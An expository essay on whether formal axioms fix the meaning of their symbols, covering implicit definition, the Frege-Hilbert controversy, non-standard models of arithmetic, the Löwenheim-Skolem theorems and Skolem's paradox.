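# Do Formal Axioms Fix What Their Symbols Mean? Skolem, Putnam and Machine Understanding

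## What axioms, models and intended meanings are

An axiom is a sentence that mathematicians accept without proof and use to prove others. Euclid opened his geometry by explaining that a point is that which has no part. Modern geometry has axioms about points and lines, and set theory has axioms about sets and membership, but neither defines these terms. How much do the axioms alone settle about what their symbols stand for?

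In the 1920s the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem used a theorem of logic to argue that axioms cannot fix the notions of set theory. Half a century later the American philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the argument from mathematics to language in general. It has since come up in debates about computer programs, which process symbols using their relations to other symbols and, on some views, have nothing else to use. The theorems are undisputed, but people disagree about what follows from them, and the disagreement is hard to understand without a few exact definitions.

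### A theory with four axioms

A formal language is a fixed stock of symbols together with exact rules for which strings of them count as sentences. Some of the symbols are logical and keep the same meaning everywhere: "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀), "there is" (∃) and the identity sign. The rest have no meaning until somebody supplies one. Take a language with a single symbol of that sort, R, where "Rxy" reads "x bears R to y". A theory is a set of sentences in such a language, and it is a first-order theory if its "all" and "some" range over objects only, never over sets or properties of objects. This one has four sentences:

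1. ∀x ¬Rxx. Nothing bears R to itself.
2. ∀x∀y∀z (Rxy ∧ Ryz → Rxz). If one thing bears R to a second and the second bears R to a third, the first bears R to the third.
3. ∀x∀y (x = y ∨ Rxy ∨ Ryx). Of any two different things, one bears R to the other.
4. ∀x∃y Rxy. Everything bears R to something.

An interpretation consists of a domain, which is a non-empty collection of objects that "all" and "some" range over, and an assignment of values to the non-logical symbols. A name gets an object from the domain, a one-place predicate gets a set of those objects, and a two-place symbol such as R gets a set of ordered pairs of them. Väänänen (2020), in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*, calls any interpretation a model, as many logicians do. The Open Logic Project's *Models and Theories* uses the word more narrowly, so that an interpretation is a model of a theory only if every sentence of the theory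 is true under it.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define "true under an interpretation", starting with the simplest formulas. "Rxy" is true of two objects, taken in order, if that pair is in the set assigned to R. "Not S" is true if S is not. A sentence beginning "for all x" is true if what comes after holds of every object in the domain. Let the domain be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give R all the pairs whose first member is smaller than the second. Axiom 4 then requires that for each number n there is a larger one, which is true because n + 1 is larger than n. The other three axioms hold as well, so this interpretation is a model of the theory.

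The integers, including the negative ones, are also a model if R again means "smaller than". But this model has a different structure, because every integer has a smaller integer, while no whole number is smaller than 0.

Two interpretations are the same in kind, or isomorphic, if their objects can be paired one to one, with none left over on either side, so that all relations match. That is, a bears R to b in one interpretation exactly when a's partner bears R to b's partner in the other. The whole numbers and the integers, each in their usual order, are not isomorphic. Suppose such a pairing existed, and let k be the integer paired with 0. Since k − 1 is below k, its partner would have to be a whole number below 0, but there is none.

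In a third interpretation, the domain is the negative integers and R stands for "greater than". If we pair each whole number n with −(n + 1), so that 0 goes with −1 and 1 with −2, then m is smaller than n exactly when m's partner is greater than n's partner. This interpretation is therefore isomorphic to the one with the whole numbers. The two share no objects, and R stands for what looks like the opposite relation, but both have the same pattern of a starting object with an endless line after it.

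Isomorphic interpretations make exactly the same sentences true. The pairing between their objects preserves the truth of the simplest sentences, and this determines the truth of every sentence built from them with "not", "and" and "for all". No extra axiom about R could therefore be true of the whole numbers but false of the negative ones under "greater than". Adding "There is something to which nothing bears R" as a fifth axiom does exclude the integers, because that sentence is true of the whole numbers and false of the integers.

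Suppose that whoever wrote the four axioms was thinking of the whole numbers. The whole numbers under "smaller than" are then the intended model, the interpretation that users of the theory think they are talking about. The integers are a non-standard model, meaning one that is not isomorphic to the intended model. People, not the four axioms, determine which model is the intended one.

Whether a non-standard model is a problem depends on what the theory is for. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro between algebraic theories, such as group theory, which mathematicians want to apply to many different structures, and theories such as arithmetic, which they intend to describe just one. The four axioms work well as a theory of endless orderings but describe the counting numbers poorly. The fifth axiom does not fix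 this, because zero together with the positive fractions satisfies all five. Adding more first-order sentences cannot rule out every non-standard model, since even the complete list of first-order truths about the whole numbers has models with extra, non-standard numbers.

A theory is categorical if all its models are isomorphic to one another. The geometer Oswald Veblen introduced the term for his twelve axioms of geometry and, as Väänänen notes, credited the philosopher John Dewey with suggesting it. Veblen wanted to show that there is "essentially only one" class of objects of which the axioms hold. The word "essentially" is needed because the axioms also hold of any other class whose members can be matched one to one with those of the first, in the same order.

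### Hilbert's beer mugs and Frege's watch

The German mathematician David Hilbert held that axioms give their terms meaning. In 1891, after hearing a lecture in Halle on the foundations of geometry, he said that one must be able to put "table, chair, and beer mug" for "point, line, and plane" without affecting the theorems. Corry (2006) explains in *The Origin of Hilbert's Axiomatic Method* that the story comes from Hilbert's student Otto Blumenthal, who told it in 1935. The remark is about proof: if a proof uses only the relations laid down in the axioms, it stays a proof whatever the nouns stand for. Hilbert still taught in his 1891 lectures, as Corry points out, that geometry depends on the senses in a way that number theory does not.

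Hilbert used this in his *Foundations of Geometry* of 1899. To show that his axioms contained no contradiction, he reread "point" as a certain kind of pair of real numbers, "line" as a certain kind of ratio of real numbers, and "lies on" as an algebraic relation between them, so that each axiom became a theorem about real numbers. Any proof of a contradiction from the axioms would then become a proof of a contradiction in the theory of real numbers, so the geometry is free of contradiction if that theory is.

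Philosophers call what such axioms do implicit definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* gives an exact account of it. For example, the axioms "there are at least two points" and "every point lies on at least two lines" define a relation among three things, P, LO and L. The relation holds when P has at least two members and each of them stands in LO to at least two members of L. Any P, LO and L that meet this condition satisfy the axioms. In the same way, the four axioms about R define a joint condition on a domain and a relation, which the whole numbers, the integers and the reversed negative integers all meet. Hilbert accepted this readily. He wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege in December 1899 that a theory is "only a scaffolding or schema of concepts" and that one could take as its points the system "love, law, chimney-sweep", provided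 the axioms held of them.

Frege thought Hilbert's approach was confused. His *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1960), the English translation of two essays he published in 1903, compares Hilbert's axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns, and Frege asks who can guarantee that the system has a solution, or only one. He then tries to use the axioms to work out whether his watch is a point. According to an early axiom, two distinct points always determine a straight line. To apply this to the watch, he would need another object that he already knew to be a point, and he would need to know what "determine" and "straight line" mean. The remaining axioms don't help him answer the question either.

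His other example is from arithmetic. Two numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is divisible by 3, so 2 and 8 are congruent. Frege replaces this definition with axioms in Hilbert's style: every number is congruent to itself, two numbers are congruent if the first is congruent to a third that is congruent to the second, and sums of congruent numbers are congruent. He asks whether anyone could learn from these that 2 is congruent to 8, and answers "Hardly!" He is right, because the axioms he states are true if "congruent" means "equal", and also true if any two numbers count as congruent.

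Frege also explained what he thought Hilbert's axioms define. "Is a prime number" expresses what he called a first-level concept, one that objects fall under. "There is a prime number" says that this concept has an instance, so "there is" expresses a second-level concept. Frege argued that Hilbert's axioms set conditions on the concept of a point as a whole. At best they define a second-level concept, which Euclid's concept of a point satisfies along with many others, including "pair of numbers" in Hilbert's own rereading. This is very nearly the modern account of implicit definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* rates Frege's description of the method above Hilbert's. The two men disagreed about whether such a definition is enough. In a part of the 1899 letter that Kenyon quotes in *Definitions* (1985), Hilbert rejects any search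 for a further definition of "point", such as one in terms of lacking extension, "because there is nothing there" to find.

Hilbert was right about consistency by his own standard, since he meant that no contradiction is provable, and a formal proof doesn't depend on what the nouns mean. But reinterpreting words can hide a conflict between their ordinary meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". If "Jones" names the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12", both sentences are true. As ordinarily meant, they cannot both be true, because a nightmare is a dream. Some interpreters think Frege had this in mind, though he never said so outright.

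Hilbert went further and told Frege that if axioms do not contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist. Frege replied with a parody in which the axioms are that every god is omnipotent and that there is at least one god. By Hilbert's reasoning, if these axioms were consistent, a god would exist.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if no contradiction is provable from a first-order theory, the theory has a model. This is the completeness theorem. (The converse is easier to prove, and is essentially Hilbert's argument about the real numbers.) The theorem partly supports Hilbert's view that consistency is enough for existence, but it barely weakens Frege's objection, because the model need not be the intended one. Frege's two axioms about gods, for example, have a model in which the domain is the whole numbers, "god" means "prime" and "omnipotent" means "greater than 1".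 Leon Henkin's later proof builds the model out of the symbols of the language itself. Väänänen remarks that completeness depends on admitting arbitrary interpretations, even of symbols like + and × whose intended meaning nobody doubts.

### Structure, reference and understanding

Axioms can fail to fix meaning in two different ways. They may leave the structure open, as the four axioms about R do by holding of both the whole numbers and the integers. Or they may fix the structure but leave open which objects have it. Even a categorical theory leaves this open, because one can make an isomorphic copy of any model by pairing its objects one to one with those of any other collection of the same size and reassigning every symbol to match. Button and Walsh observe that this method can produce a model of arithmetic in which "27" names any entity one likes.

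Set theorists have two standard ways of building the whole numbers out of sets, both starting from the empty set. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each later number is the set whose only member is the number before it. In John von Neumann's, each number is the set of all the numbers before it. So 1 is a member of 3 in von Neumann's version but not in Zermelo's, but both versions give the same arithmetic.

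If the axioms leave the structure open, one can look for more axioms or a stronger logic. If they leave the objects open, adding sentences will not help in any logic where isomorphic interpretations make the same sentences true, so something outside the theory has to settle which objects are meant. It is also less clear that leaving the objects open is always a failure. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that only the relations among the numbers matter in arithmetic, but hardly anyone would be satisfied with a theory of cats that was equally true of cherries.

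Whether given axioms fix a structure is a mathematical question that a proof can answer. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing or things it is about. Asking whether axioms fix reference partly involves asking what else might fix it, such as causes or the habits of speakers. A third question is whether a person or machine that has only the axioms understands them.

A student who has learned only the four sentences about R can prove that there are infinitely many things. Starting from any thing, axiom 4 gives her a next one, then another, and the sequence never returns to an earlier thing, because by axiom 2 that thing would then bear R to itself, contrary to axiom 1. Hilbert's view may imply that she has nothing left to learn about what "R" means, whereas for Frege she has learned things in the wrong order, because one first grasps a relation and then sees that the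 axioms are true of it. Whether she understands "R" does not depend on how many models the theory has. Children learn to pick the smaller of two numbers without meeting an axiom, so a proof that some set of axioms leaves the meaning of "smaller than" open does not yet show that it is open for them.

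## Why first-order axioms have models nobody intended

Nobody would use the four axioms about R to describe the counting numbers. The usual first-order theory of the numbers is Peano arithmetic, named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who published axioms for arithmetic in 1889. Its language has the symbols 0, S, + and ×, where "Sx" stands for the successor of x, the next number after it. Six of the axioms are short. Reid (2018) lists them in *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem*, with "x + 1" for "Sx":

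- P1. ∀x ¬(Sx = 0). Zero is not the successor of anything.
- P2. ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y). Different numbers have different successors.
- P3. ∀x (x + 0 = x).
- P4. ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)).
- P5. ∀x (x × 0 = 0).
- P6. ∀x∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x).

P3 and P4 fix how to add. For example, 2 + 2 is SS0 + SS0. Applying P4 twice gives SS(SS0 + 0), and P3 then gives SSSS0, which is 4. P5 and P6 do the same for multiplication. Order needs no separate symbol, since "x < y" can abbreviate "there is a z such that x + Sz = y".

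The remaining axioms express induction. In its everyday form, induction is the principle that any set of numbers that contains 0, and contains the successor of each of its members, contains every number. A first-order theory cannot quantify over sets, so Peano arithmetic replaces the set with a formula φ(x), such as "x is even or x is odd", and has a separate axiom for each formula:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x)

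There is one induction axiom for each formula φ. If φ is true of 0, and true of the successor of anything it is true of, then φ is true of everything. Since there are infinitely many formulas, there are infinitely many axioms, though a computer can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

The replacement weakens induction. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all the formulas in a single numbered list. A set whose members fit in such a list is countable. Georg Cantor showed that the sets of whole numbers do not fit in one. Given any list of them, the set of all n that do not belong to the nth set on the list differs from every set on it. Most sets of numbers therefore correspond to no formula, and no induction axiom covers them. This matters even though nobody will ever describe most of those sets, and the successor function alone is enough to show how.

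### Loops and two-way chains

P1 and P2 alone ensure that every model contains a copy of the whole numbers. Starting from 0 and taking successors gives 0, S0, SS0 and so on, which are all different. If two of them were equal, P2 would let us repeatedly strip an S from both sides until 0 equalled a successor, which P1 rules out. We call the members of this copy the model's ordinary numbers.

P1 and P2 do not exclude further objects. Three more, A, B and C, could form a loop, with SA = B, SB = C and SC = A. Others could form a chain without beginning or end, …, −2\*, −1\*, 0\*, 1\*, 2\*, …, in which S moves one step to the right. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, a dialogue about logic, opens with a picture of such a loop and chain beside the ordinary numbers. There could also be another object besides 0 that is not a successor, with its own endless line after it.

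Induction rules out the loop. Let φ(x) be "x ≠ SSSx". It is true of 0 by P1. If it is true of x, it is true of Sx, because SSSSx = Sx would give SSSx = x by P2. So by induction no object is three steps from itself, and the same argument works for loops of any other length. To rule out the extra starting point, let φ(x) be "x is 0 or x is the successor of something". This is true of 0 and of every successor, so by induction it is true of everything.

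The induction axioms do not rule out the two-way chains. Barnes and Monro (1974) proved in *A simple model for a weak system of arithmetic* that, with 0 and S as the only symbols, the models of P1, P2 and all the induction axioms are exactly the copies of the whole numbers with zero or more two-way chains added.

To rule out a chain, an induction axiom would need a formula that is true of all the ordinary numbers and false of the chain. In this small language, every formula is equivalent to one without "for all" or "there is". Such a formula is a combination of equations like "x = SSS0", each of which is true of everything, of nothing or of a single object. So every formula about x is true of finitely many objects or of all but finitely many, a fact that Engler and Zayton (2026) use in *Rigid Theories* to study which rereadings of a theory its own axioms permit. There are infinitely many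 ordinary numbers and infinitely many members of the chain, so no formula separates them.

Engler and Zayton build a simple model of this kind from pairs of ordinary numbers. The pairs (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), … play the part of 0, 1, 2, …. The chain is …, (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), ….

If "smaller than" is added to the language, the chains can still come in any linear order. Galeotti and Löwe (2022) show in *Order Types of Models of Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* that the ordinary numbers followed by chains in any such order satisfy every induction axiom in 0, S and <. With addition, however, no model has exactly one chain. If w belongs to a chain, then w + w is greater than w + 1, w + 2 and so on, so it must belong to a later chain. One speaker in the dialogue hopes to extend this argument until the chains require so many other chains that a contradiction appears and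 only the ordinary numbers are left.

### A number above all the others

We can prove that there is no contradiction using the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences has a model, the whole set has one. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which we can derive a contradiction from any set of first-order sentences that has no model. The derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences cannot have a model either.

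Let T be the set of all first-order sentences in the language of arithmetic that are true of the whole numbers. T includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic and a great deal that does not follow from them. Add a new name, c, and infinitely many new axioms:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Any finite selection from the enlarged set contains only finitely many of the axioms about c, so there is a largest k for which it contains "c > k". The whole numbers, with c standing for k + 1, are a model of the selection. Every finite part of the enlarged set therefore has a model, so by compactness the whole set has one too. In that model c stands for an object greater than every ordinary number. If we delete the name c from the language, the object is still in the model and every sentence of T is still true.

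This model is not isomorphic to the whole numbers. An isomorphism would have to pair 0 with 0, 1 with S0, 2 with SS0 and so on, which uses up all the whole numbers and leaves the object c names without a partner. The model's extra objects are non-standard numbers. The Open Logic Project's *Models of Arithmetic* has almost the same proof, with "c ≠ n" in place of "c > n". Skolem proved the result in 1934 with a longer proof, as Reid notes.

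T already contains every first-order truth about the whole numbers, and everything in T is also true in the non-standard model. Any first-order axiom that ruled out the non-standard model would therefore be false of the whole numbers.

Peano arithmetic leaves more open than T does, because different arithmetical sentences can be true in different models of it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the axioms do not imply the sentence that expresses their own consistency, roughly "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from these axioms". Adding the negation of that sentence therefore produces no contradiction, so by the completeness theorem the resulting theory has a model. In that model, as the Open Logic Project explains, some object satisfies the formula "x encodes a proof of a contradiction". No ordinary number satisfies it, so the object is non-standard. In some models, a computer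 program that really runs for ever also halts at a non-standard "time".

### The order of a non-standard model

Let w be a non-standard number in a model of Peano arithmetic. For each ordinary number n, the axioms imply that anything smaller than n + 1 is one of 0, 1, …, n, so w is greater than every ordinary number. The numbers a finite number of steps from w, in either direction, are ordered like the integers.

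There is no last chain, because w + w is always in a later chain than w. If they shared a chain, w + w would equal w + n for some ordinary n, and cancelling w would give w = n, which is impossible because w is non-standard. There is no first chain either. By induction, every number is v + v or v + v + 1 for some v. If w is non-standard, so is its half v, and v lies in an earlier chain than w. There is also a chain between any two others. If x and y are in different chains, their midpoint, rounded down if necessary, is in neither. If it were n steps from x for some ordinary n, y would be 2n or 2n + 1 steps from x, so x and y would share a chain. The same reasoning applies to y.

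*Math 260A* (Dougherty 2012), notes on lectures by the logician Sam Buss, gives a numerical version. Suppose w is a multiple of 6, and w/2 and w/3 lie in the same chain, 17 steps apart. Their difference is w/6, so w is 102, an ordinary number.

A dense order without endpoints has no first or last member and has another member between any two. The rational numbers are one example, and every countable order of this kind is isomorphic to them. So the chains in a countable non-standard model are ordered like the rationals. The model begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by a copy of the integers for every rational number.

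All countable non-standard models of Peano arithmetic therefore have the same order. They differ in how they add and multiply, and there are as many of them, up to isomorphism, as there are real numbers. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, points to prime divisors as a way to see why there are so many. By compactness, for any set of primes, T has a countable model with a number that is divisible by every prime in the set and by no other ordinary prime. A countable model can contain such numbers for only countably many sets of primes, but there are as many sets of primes as real numbers. By a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, no computer program can carry out both addition and multiplication in any of these models.

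Viewed from outside, the ordinary numbers in such a model break the everyday principle of induction, because they include 0 and the successor of each of their members but are not all of the model's objects. The induction axioms are still true in the model, so no formula can be true of exactly the ordinary numbers. If some formula φ were true of exactly those numbers, it would be true of 0, and true of Sx whenever it was true of x. The induction axiom for φ would then make it true of every object, including the non-standard ones.

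Galeotti and Löwe also prove the converse. Call a set a proper cut if it is neither empty nor the whole domain and, for each member, also contains its successor and everything smaller. All the induction axioms hold in a theory exactly when no formula defines a proper cut in any of its models. So when the axioms hold, no formula in the language of arithmetic can define where the ordinary numbers stop. Induction for all sets excludes the extra numbers, but it needs second-order logic.

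### Models of every infinite size

Non-standard numbers make a model longer. First-order axioms also fail to settle how many objects there are, if they have an infinite model at all. This is the content of two theorems that carry the names of Leopold Löwenheim, who proved the first version in 1915, and Skolem, who improved the proof in 1920. For a language with countably many symbols they come to this:

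- **Downward.** Let M be an infinite interpretation and X a countable set of objects in its domain. Then there is a countable interpretation N that contains X, is part of M, and agrees with M about the truth of every formula for objects in N.
- **Upward.** Let M be an infinite interpretation. For every size larger than M's there is an interpretation of that size that contains a copy of M and agrees with M in the same way.

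"Agrees about every formula" is a strong condition, and Hart (2012), in *Applications of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. Part I*, gives the rational numbers as an example that fails it. They are a part of the real numbers closed under addition and multiplication, but "there is an x such that x × x = 1 + 1" is true in the reals and false in the rationals. The rationals lack a witness, an object that makes the "there is" sentence true. The proof of the downward theorem adds all the missing witnesses.

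For each formula ψ(y, x₁, …, xₙ), we choose a witness function. It takes any objects a₁, …, aₙ of M and returns an object b such that ψ(b, a₁, …, aₙ) is true in M, if there is one. If there is none, it returns some object fixed in advance. For the formula y × y = x over the reals, the function could return 3 or −3 when given 9. Logicians call these Skolem functions.

We next close X under the witness functions. Let X₀ be X together with the fixed object. Let X₁ be X₀ together with every value that any witness function gives for objects in X₀. We form X₂ from X₁ in the same way, and so on. Let N be the set of all objects that appear at some stage.

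The language has countably many formulas, and a countable set has countably many finite sequences of members, so each stage adds at most countably many objects. There are countably many stages, and the union of countably many countable sets is countable.

*N agrees with M.* They agree on the simplest formulas because N takes over M's relations and functions. If they agree on some formulas, they also agree on any formula built from those with "not" and "and". The remaining case is a formula of the form "there is a y such that ψ", where N and M already agree on ψ. If the formula is true in N, some b in N makes ψ true in N, and therefore in M. Suppose instead that the formula is true in M of some objects a₁, …, aₙ in N. Since there are finitely many of these objects, all have appeared by some stage k. The witness function for ψ returns a suitable b, which is in the set by stage k + 1, so N contains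 a witness. Since "for all" means "there is no … such that not", this covers every formula.

Choosing a value for every function at once takes some form of the axiom of choice. Kirst and Zeng (2026), in *Blurred Drinker Paradoxes and Blurred Choice Axioms*, recall that over ordinary logic the downward theorem is equivalent to dependent choice, the principle that if everything bears a relation to something, there is an endless sequence in which each member bears that relation to the next. They also analyse what the theorem needs without the law of excluded middle, and a computer has checked their proofs. Skolem showed in 1922 how to avoid choice if the countable model need not lie inside M.

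The upward theorem follows from compactness. We give every object of M a name and collect all the sentences that are then true in M. We then add as many new names as the desired size, with an axiom "c ≠ d" for each pair of them. Any finite set of these sentences mentions only finitely many new names, and since M is infinite, those names can refer to different objects in M. By compactness, the whole set therefore has a model, which is at least as large as desired, and a version of the downward argument reduces it to the exact size. Skolem did not believe in uncountable sets and rejected this theorem, although it bears his name.

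A first-order theory with an infinite model has models of different sizes. Isomorphic models have the same size, so no such theory is categorical. This includes set theory, which has a countable model if it has any model.

### The real numbers without π

Sometimes we can say exactly what the downward construction produces. One example is the real numbers with the vocabulary of ordered fields (0, 1, +, × and <). A real number is algebraic if it is a root of some polynomial with integer coefficients, not all of them zero. The number √2 is algebraic because it is a root of x² − 2. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not algebraic. There are countably many polynomials of this kind and each has finitely many roots, so the real algebraic numbers are countable.

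The real algebraic numbers nevertheless satisfy every first-order sentence in this vocabulary that the reals satisfy. This follows from Tarski's theorem that, over the reals, every formula in the vocabulary is equivalent to one without quantifiers. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "b² ≥ 4c". A formula about y without quantifiers is a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in y. If the other numbers in the formula are algebraic, its polynomials change sign only at finitely many points, all of them algebraic. The real numbers that satisfy the formula therefore form finitely many isolated points and intervals with algebraic endpoints. If any real number satisfies the formula, some algebraic number does too, because the isolated points are algebraic and every interval contains a fraction.

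The witness functions can therefore always return algebraic numbers. If we choose them that way, closing the set {0, 1} under them produces only algebraic numbers. It produces every real algebraic number, because each can be defined by a formula, for example as the second smallest root of a particular polynomial, and the witness function for that formula can return only that number. So N is the set of real algebraic numbers.

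The absence of π doesn't change which sentences are true, because any formula true of π is also true of every number in some small interval around it, and that interval contains algebraic numbers. The algebraic numbers do break one of the usual axioms for the reals, which says that every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The set of algebraic numbers below π has no least upper bound among the algebraic numbers. But this axiom, like everyday induction, is about all sets. Its first-order replacement covers only sets that some formula defines, and no formula defines the set of algebraic numbers below π.

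### What first-order axioms can pin down

The theorems above concern infinite models, and finite ones behave differently. If an interpretation has finitely many objects and its language has finitely many symbols, one sentence describes it completely. Suppose there are three objects, and R holds only from the first to the second and from the second to the third. The sentence is "there are x, y and z, all different, such that everything is one of them, Rxy, Ryz, and R holds in none of the seven remaining cases". All models of this sentence are isomorphic.

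No first-order theory has all the finite interpretations, and only those, as its models. If a theory has models of every finite size, we can add the sentences "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on. The theory has a model satisfying any finite selection of these sentences, so by compactness it has a model satisfying all of them, which must be infinite.

Some theories with infinite models do have only one countable model, up to isomorphism. One is the theory of dense orders without endpoints, which adds to the four axioms about R that everything has something that bears R to it and that between any two objects there is a third. Cantor showed that its countable models are all isomorphic, and we can prove this by pairing the members of any two of them, A and B, step by step. We list the members of each, then give the first unpaired member of A a partner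 in B that stands in the same position relative to the finitely many members already paired. There is always a suitable partner because B is dense and has no endpoints. We then do the same starting from B and keep alternating, so every member of either list eventually gets a partner.

Uniqueness fails for uncountable models. The real numbers satisfy the axioms, and so do the real numbers followed by a copy of the rationals. The two models have the same size, but only the second has members with just countably many others after them.

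The theory of successor with induction has many countable models but, up to isomorphism, exactly one model of each uncountable size. A countable model can have any finite number of two-way chains, including none, or countably infinitely many, and models with different numbers of chains are not isomorphic. Since each chain is countable, an uncountable model must have as many chains as it has elements, so its size determines its structure. Barnes and Monro used this to show that the theory settles every sentence in its language. If it left a sentence open, the sentence would be true in one model and false in another. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorems, both models could have the same uncountable size. They would then be isomorphic, but isomorphic models agree on every sentence. The axioms therefore settle every sentence about 0 and S, but they do not determine whether a model contains anything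 besides 0, 1, 2 and so on.

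## Skolem's paradox: sets that are uncountable only from inside

The language of set theory, unlike that of successor, can express the claim that some infinite sets are larger than others. The axioms of set theory imply this claim, yet by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem they have a countable model if they have any model.

The standard axioms form a first-order theory, ZFC, named after Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. Its only non-logical symbol is ∈, for "is a member of". Everything in ZFC is a set. Whole numbers are sets, usually defined in von Neumann's way, and a function is a set of ordered pairs. Two kinds of axiom matter here. The power set axiom gives every set x a power set, whose members are exactly the subsets of x. The separation axioms, one for each formula, guarantee that every set x has a subset containing exactly the members of x that satisfy the formula.

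Let ω be the set of whole numbers. Cantor's argument that no list contains every set of whole numbers can be carried out in ZFC, so the ZFC axioms imply that the power set of ω is uncountable. The real numbers can be paired one to one with the sets of whole numbers, so they are uncountable too, and set theorists often use these sets in their place. But a countable model of ZFC has only countably many objects in its domain, so it is unclear how one of them could have uncountably many members.

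### The missing list

Let M be a countable model of ZFC, and let p be the object in M that satisfies "x is the power set of ω". The sentence "p is uncountable" is true in M. It abbreviates "there is no function f from ω onto p", where such an f would list p's members. When the sentence is interpreted in M, "there is" ranges only over the objects in M, so the sentence is true as long as none of them is such a function.

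Since M's domain is countable, there is a list of everything that bears M's membership relation to p, but that list isn't one of M's objects. The paradox comes from reading "there is no f" both as a claim about M's objects and as a claim about all functions. Timothy Bays, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, compares this to looking for one's direct deposits in the local riverbank.

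An example shows how a model can satisfy every axiom and still lack the list. Suppose there is a model U whose objects are sets, whose ∈ is real membership, and which contains every set of whole numbers and every member of each of its objects. (ZFC cannot prove that U exists, but few set theorists doubt it.) The downward construction gives a countable part N of U in which the same sentences are true. If a formula is true of exactly one object in U, its witness function must return that object, so N contains it. N therefore contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, as well as ω, π and the genuine, uncountable power set of ω. N is still countable because it contains only countably many of that power set's members.

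We can now trim N. Working up from the empty set, we replace each set in N with the set of the trimmed versions of its members in N. The whole numbers and every set of whole numbers in N stay the same. The power set of ω shrinks to a countable set P, which contains just those sets of whole numbers that are in N. The result, M, is isomorphic to N, so it is a model of ZFC. M is also transitive, which means that its objects are sets, its ∈ is real membership, and every member of an object in M is also in M.

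P is the set of "reals" in M, and because P is countable, we can list its members as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Let D be the set of all n that do not belong to sₙ. D differs from every set on the list, so it is not in P. It is not in M either, since P contains every set of whole numbers that M contains. If the list itself, the function that takes n to sₙ, were in M, a separation axiom would put D in M too. So the list is not in M.

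M satisfies the power set axiom in the same limited way. P contains every subset of ω that is in M, and the axiom, interpreted in M, requires no more than that.

### What stays the same from model to model

A formula is absolute for transitive models if, for any objects in a transitive model, it is true of them in the model exactly when it is true of them in the universe of all sets. "x has two members" is absolute because checking it requires looking only at the members of x, and a transitive model that contains x contains all of them. "f is a list of the members of x" is absolute for the same reason.

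"x is uncountable" is not absolute, because it means that no list of x's members exists, and a model may lack a list that exists outside it. For example, P is uncountable in M but actually countable. "y is the power set of x" is not absolute either, because P is the power set of ω in M although the real power set is much larger. But if a transitive model contains a list of x, then x really is countable, and it stays countable in every larger transitive model.

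The objects in a non-transitive model need not be sets, but we can still ask how many of them bear the model's membership relation to a given object. In every model, an object satisfies "x has seventeen members" exactly when seventeen objects bear that relation to it. But the same is not true of "x is finite". By the compactness argument that produced non-standard numbers, some models of ZFC have a "whole number" that satisfies "x is finite" but has infinitely many members. As Bays points out, this cannot happen if ∈ is real membership, and the line between countable and uncountable is then the first distinction of size that first-order axioms fail to capture.

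### Skolem's address of 1922

Skolem presented the paradox and its solution at a congress of Scandinavian mathematicians in Helsinki in 1922, but he had told a colleague in Göttingen about it in the winter of 1915–16. *Zermelo and the Skolem Paradox* (van Dalen and Ebbinghaus, 1998) reports that he thought set theory was obviously not a satisfactory ultimate foundation for mathematics, and that he published only when he saw, to his surprise, how many mathematicians thought the axioms provided one.

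The address criticized Zermelo's 1908 axioms. His separation axiom allowed any "definite" property to pick out a subset, but did not make clear which properties are definite. Skolem proposed that a property is definite if a first-order formula expresses it. He regarded this as an obvious correction, but it allows the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem to apply to the axioms, and Zermelo never accepted it.

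Skolem explained the paradox by distinguishing sets from collections. "In the axiomatization," he wrote, "'set' does not mean an arbitrarily defined collection". A set is only an object in the domain that stands in the relations the axioms lay down. We may be able to define a collection of these objects that corresponds to no set in the domain, and the list of P is such a collection. He concluded that set-theoretic notions are relative and that this relativity is "inseparably bound up with every thoroughgoing axiomatization". He also objected that Zermelo's explanation of sets was circular, because it relied on a domain of objects, which is already something like a set.

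Skolem correctly suspected that a set could be finite in a model while having infinitely many members, and that one could add a new set of whole numbers to a model without violating the axioms. Paul Cohen found a way to add such a set in 1963.

Skolem's doubts did not extend to arithmetic, which he called "clear, natural and not open to question". In a 1923 paper, he set out to base it on recursive definitions, like P3 and P4 for addition, without using "all" or "some" over an infinite domain. On this view, mathematics starts from the whole numbers and what one can define or construct from them.

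It is less clear whether Skolem already rejected uncountable sets altogether in 1922. Benacerraf reads the address as an argument only against axiomatic set theory as a foundation. Janè (2001), in *Reflections on Skolem's Relativity of Set-Theoretical Concepts*, replies that Skolem thought the older, informal set theory was contradictory, which left him no other set theory to defend. Skolem clearly rejected uncountable sets later. In 1929 he wrote that one could introduce the uncountable only by "a pure dogma", and in 1941 he called it a fiction.

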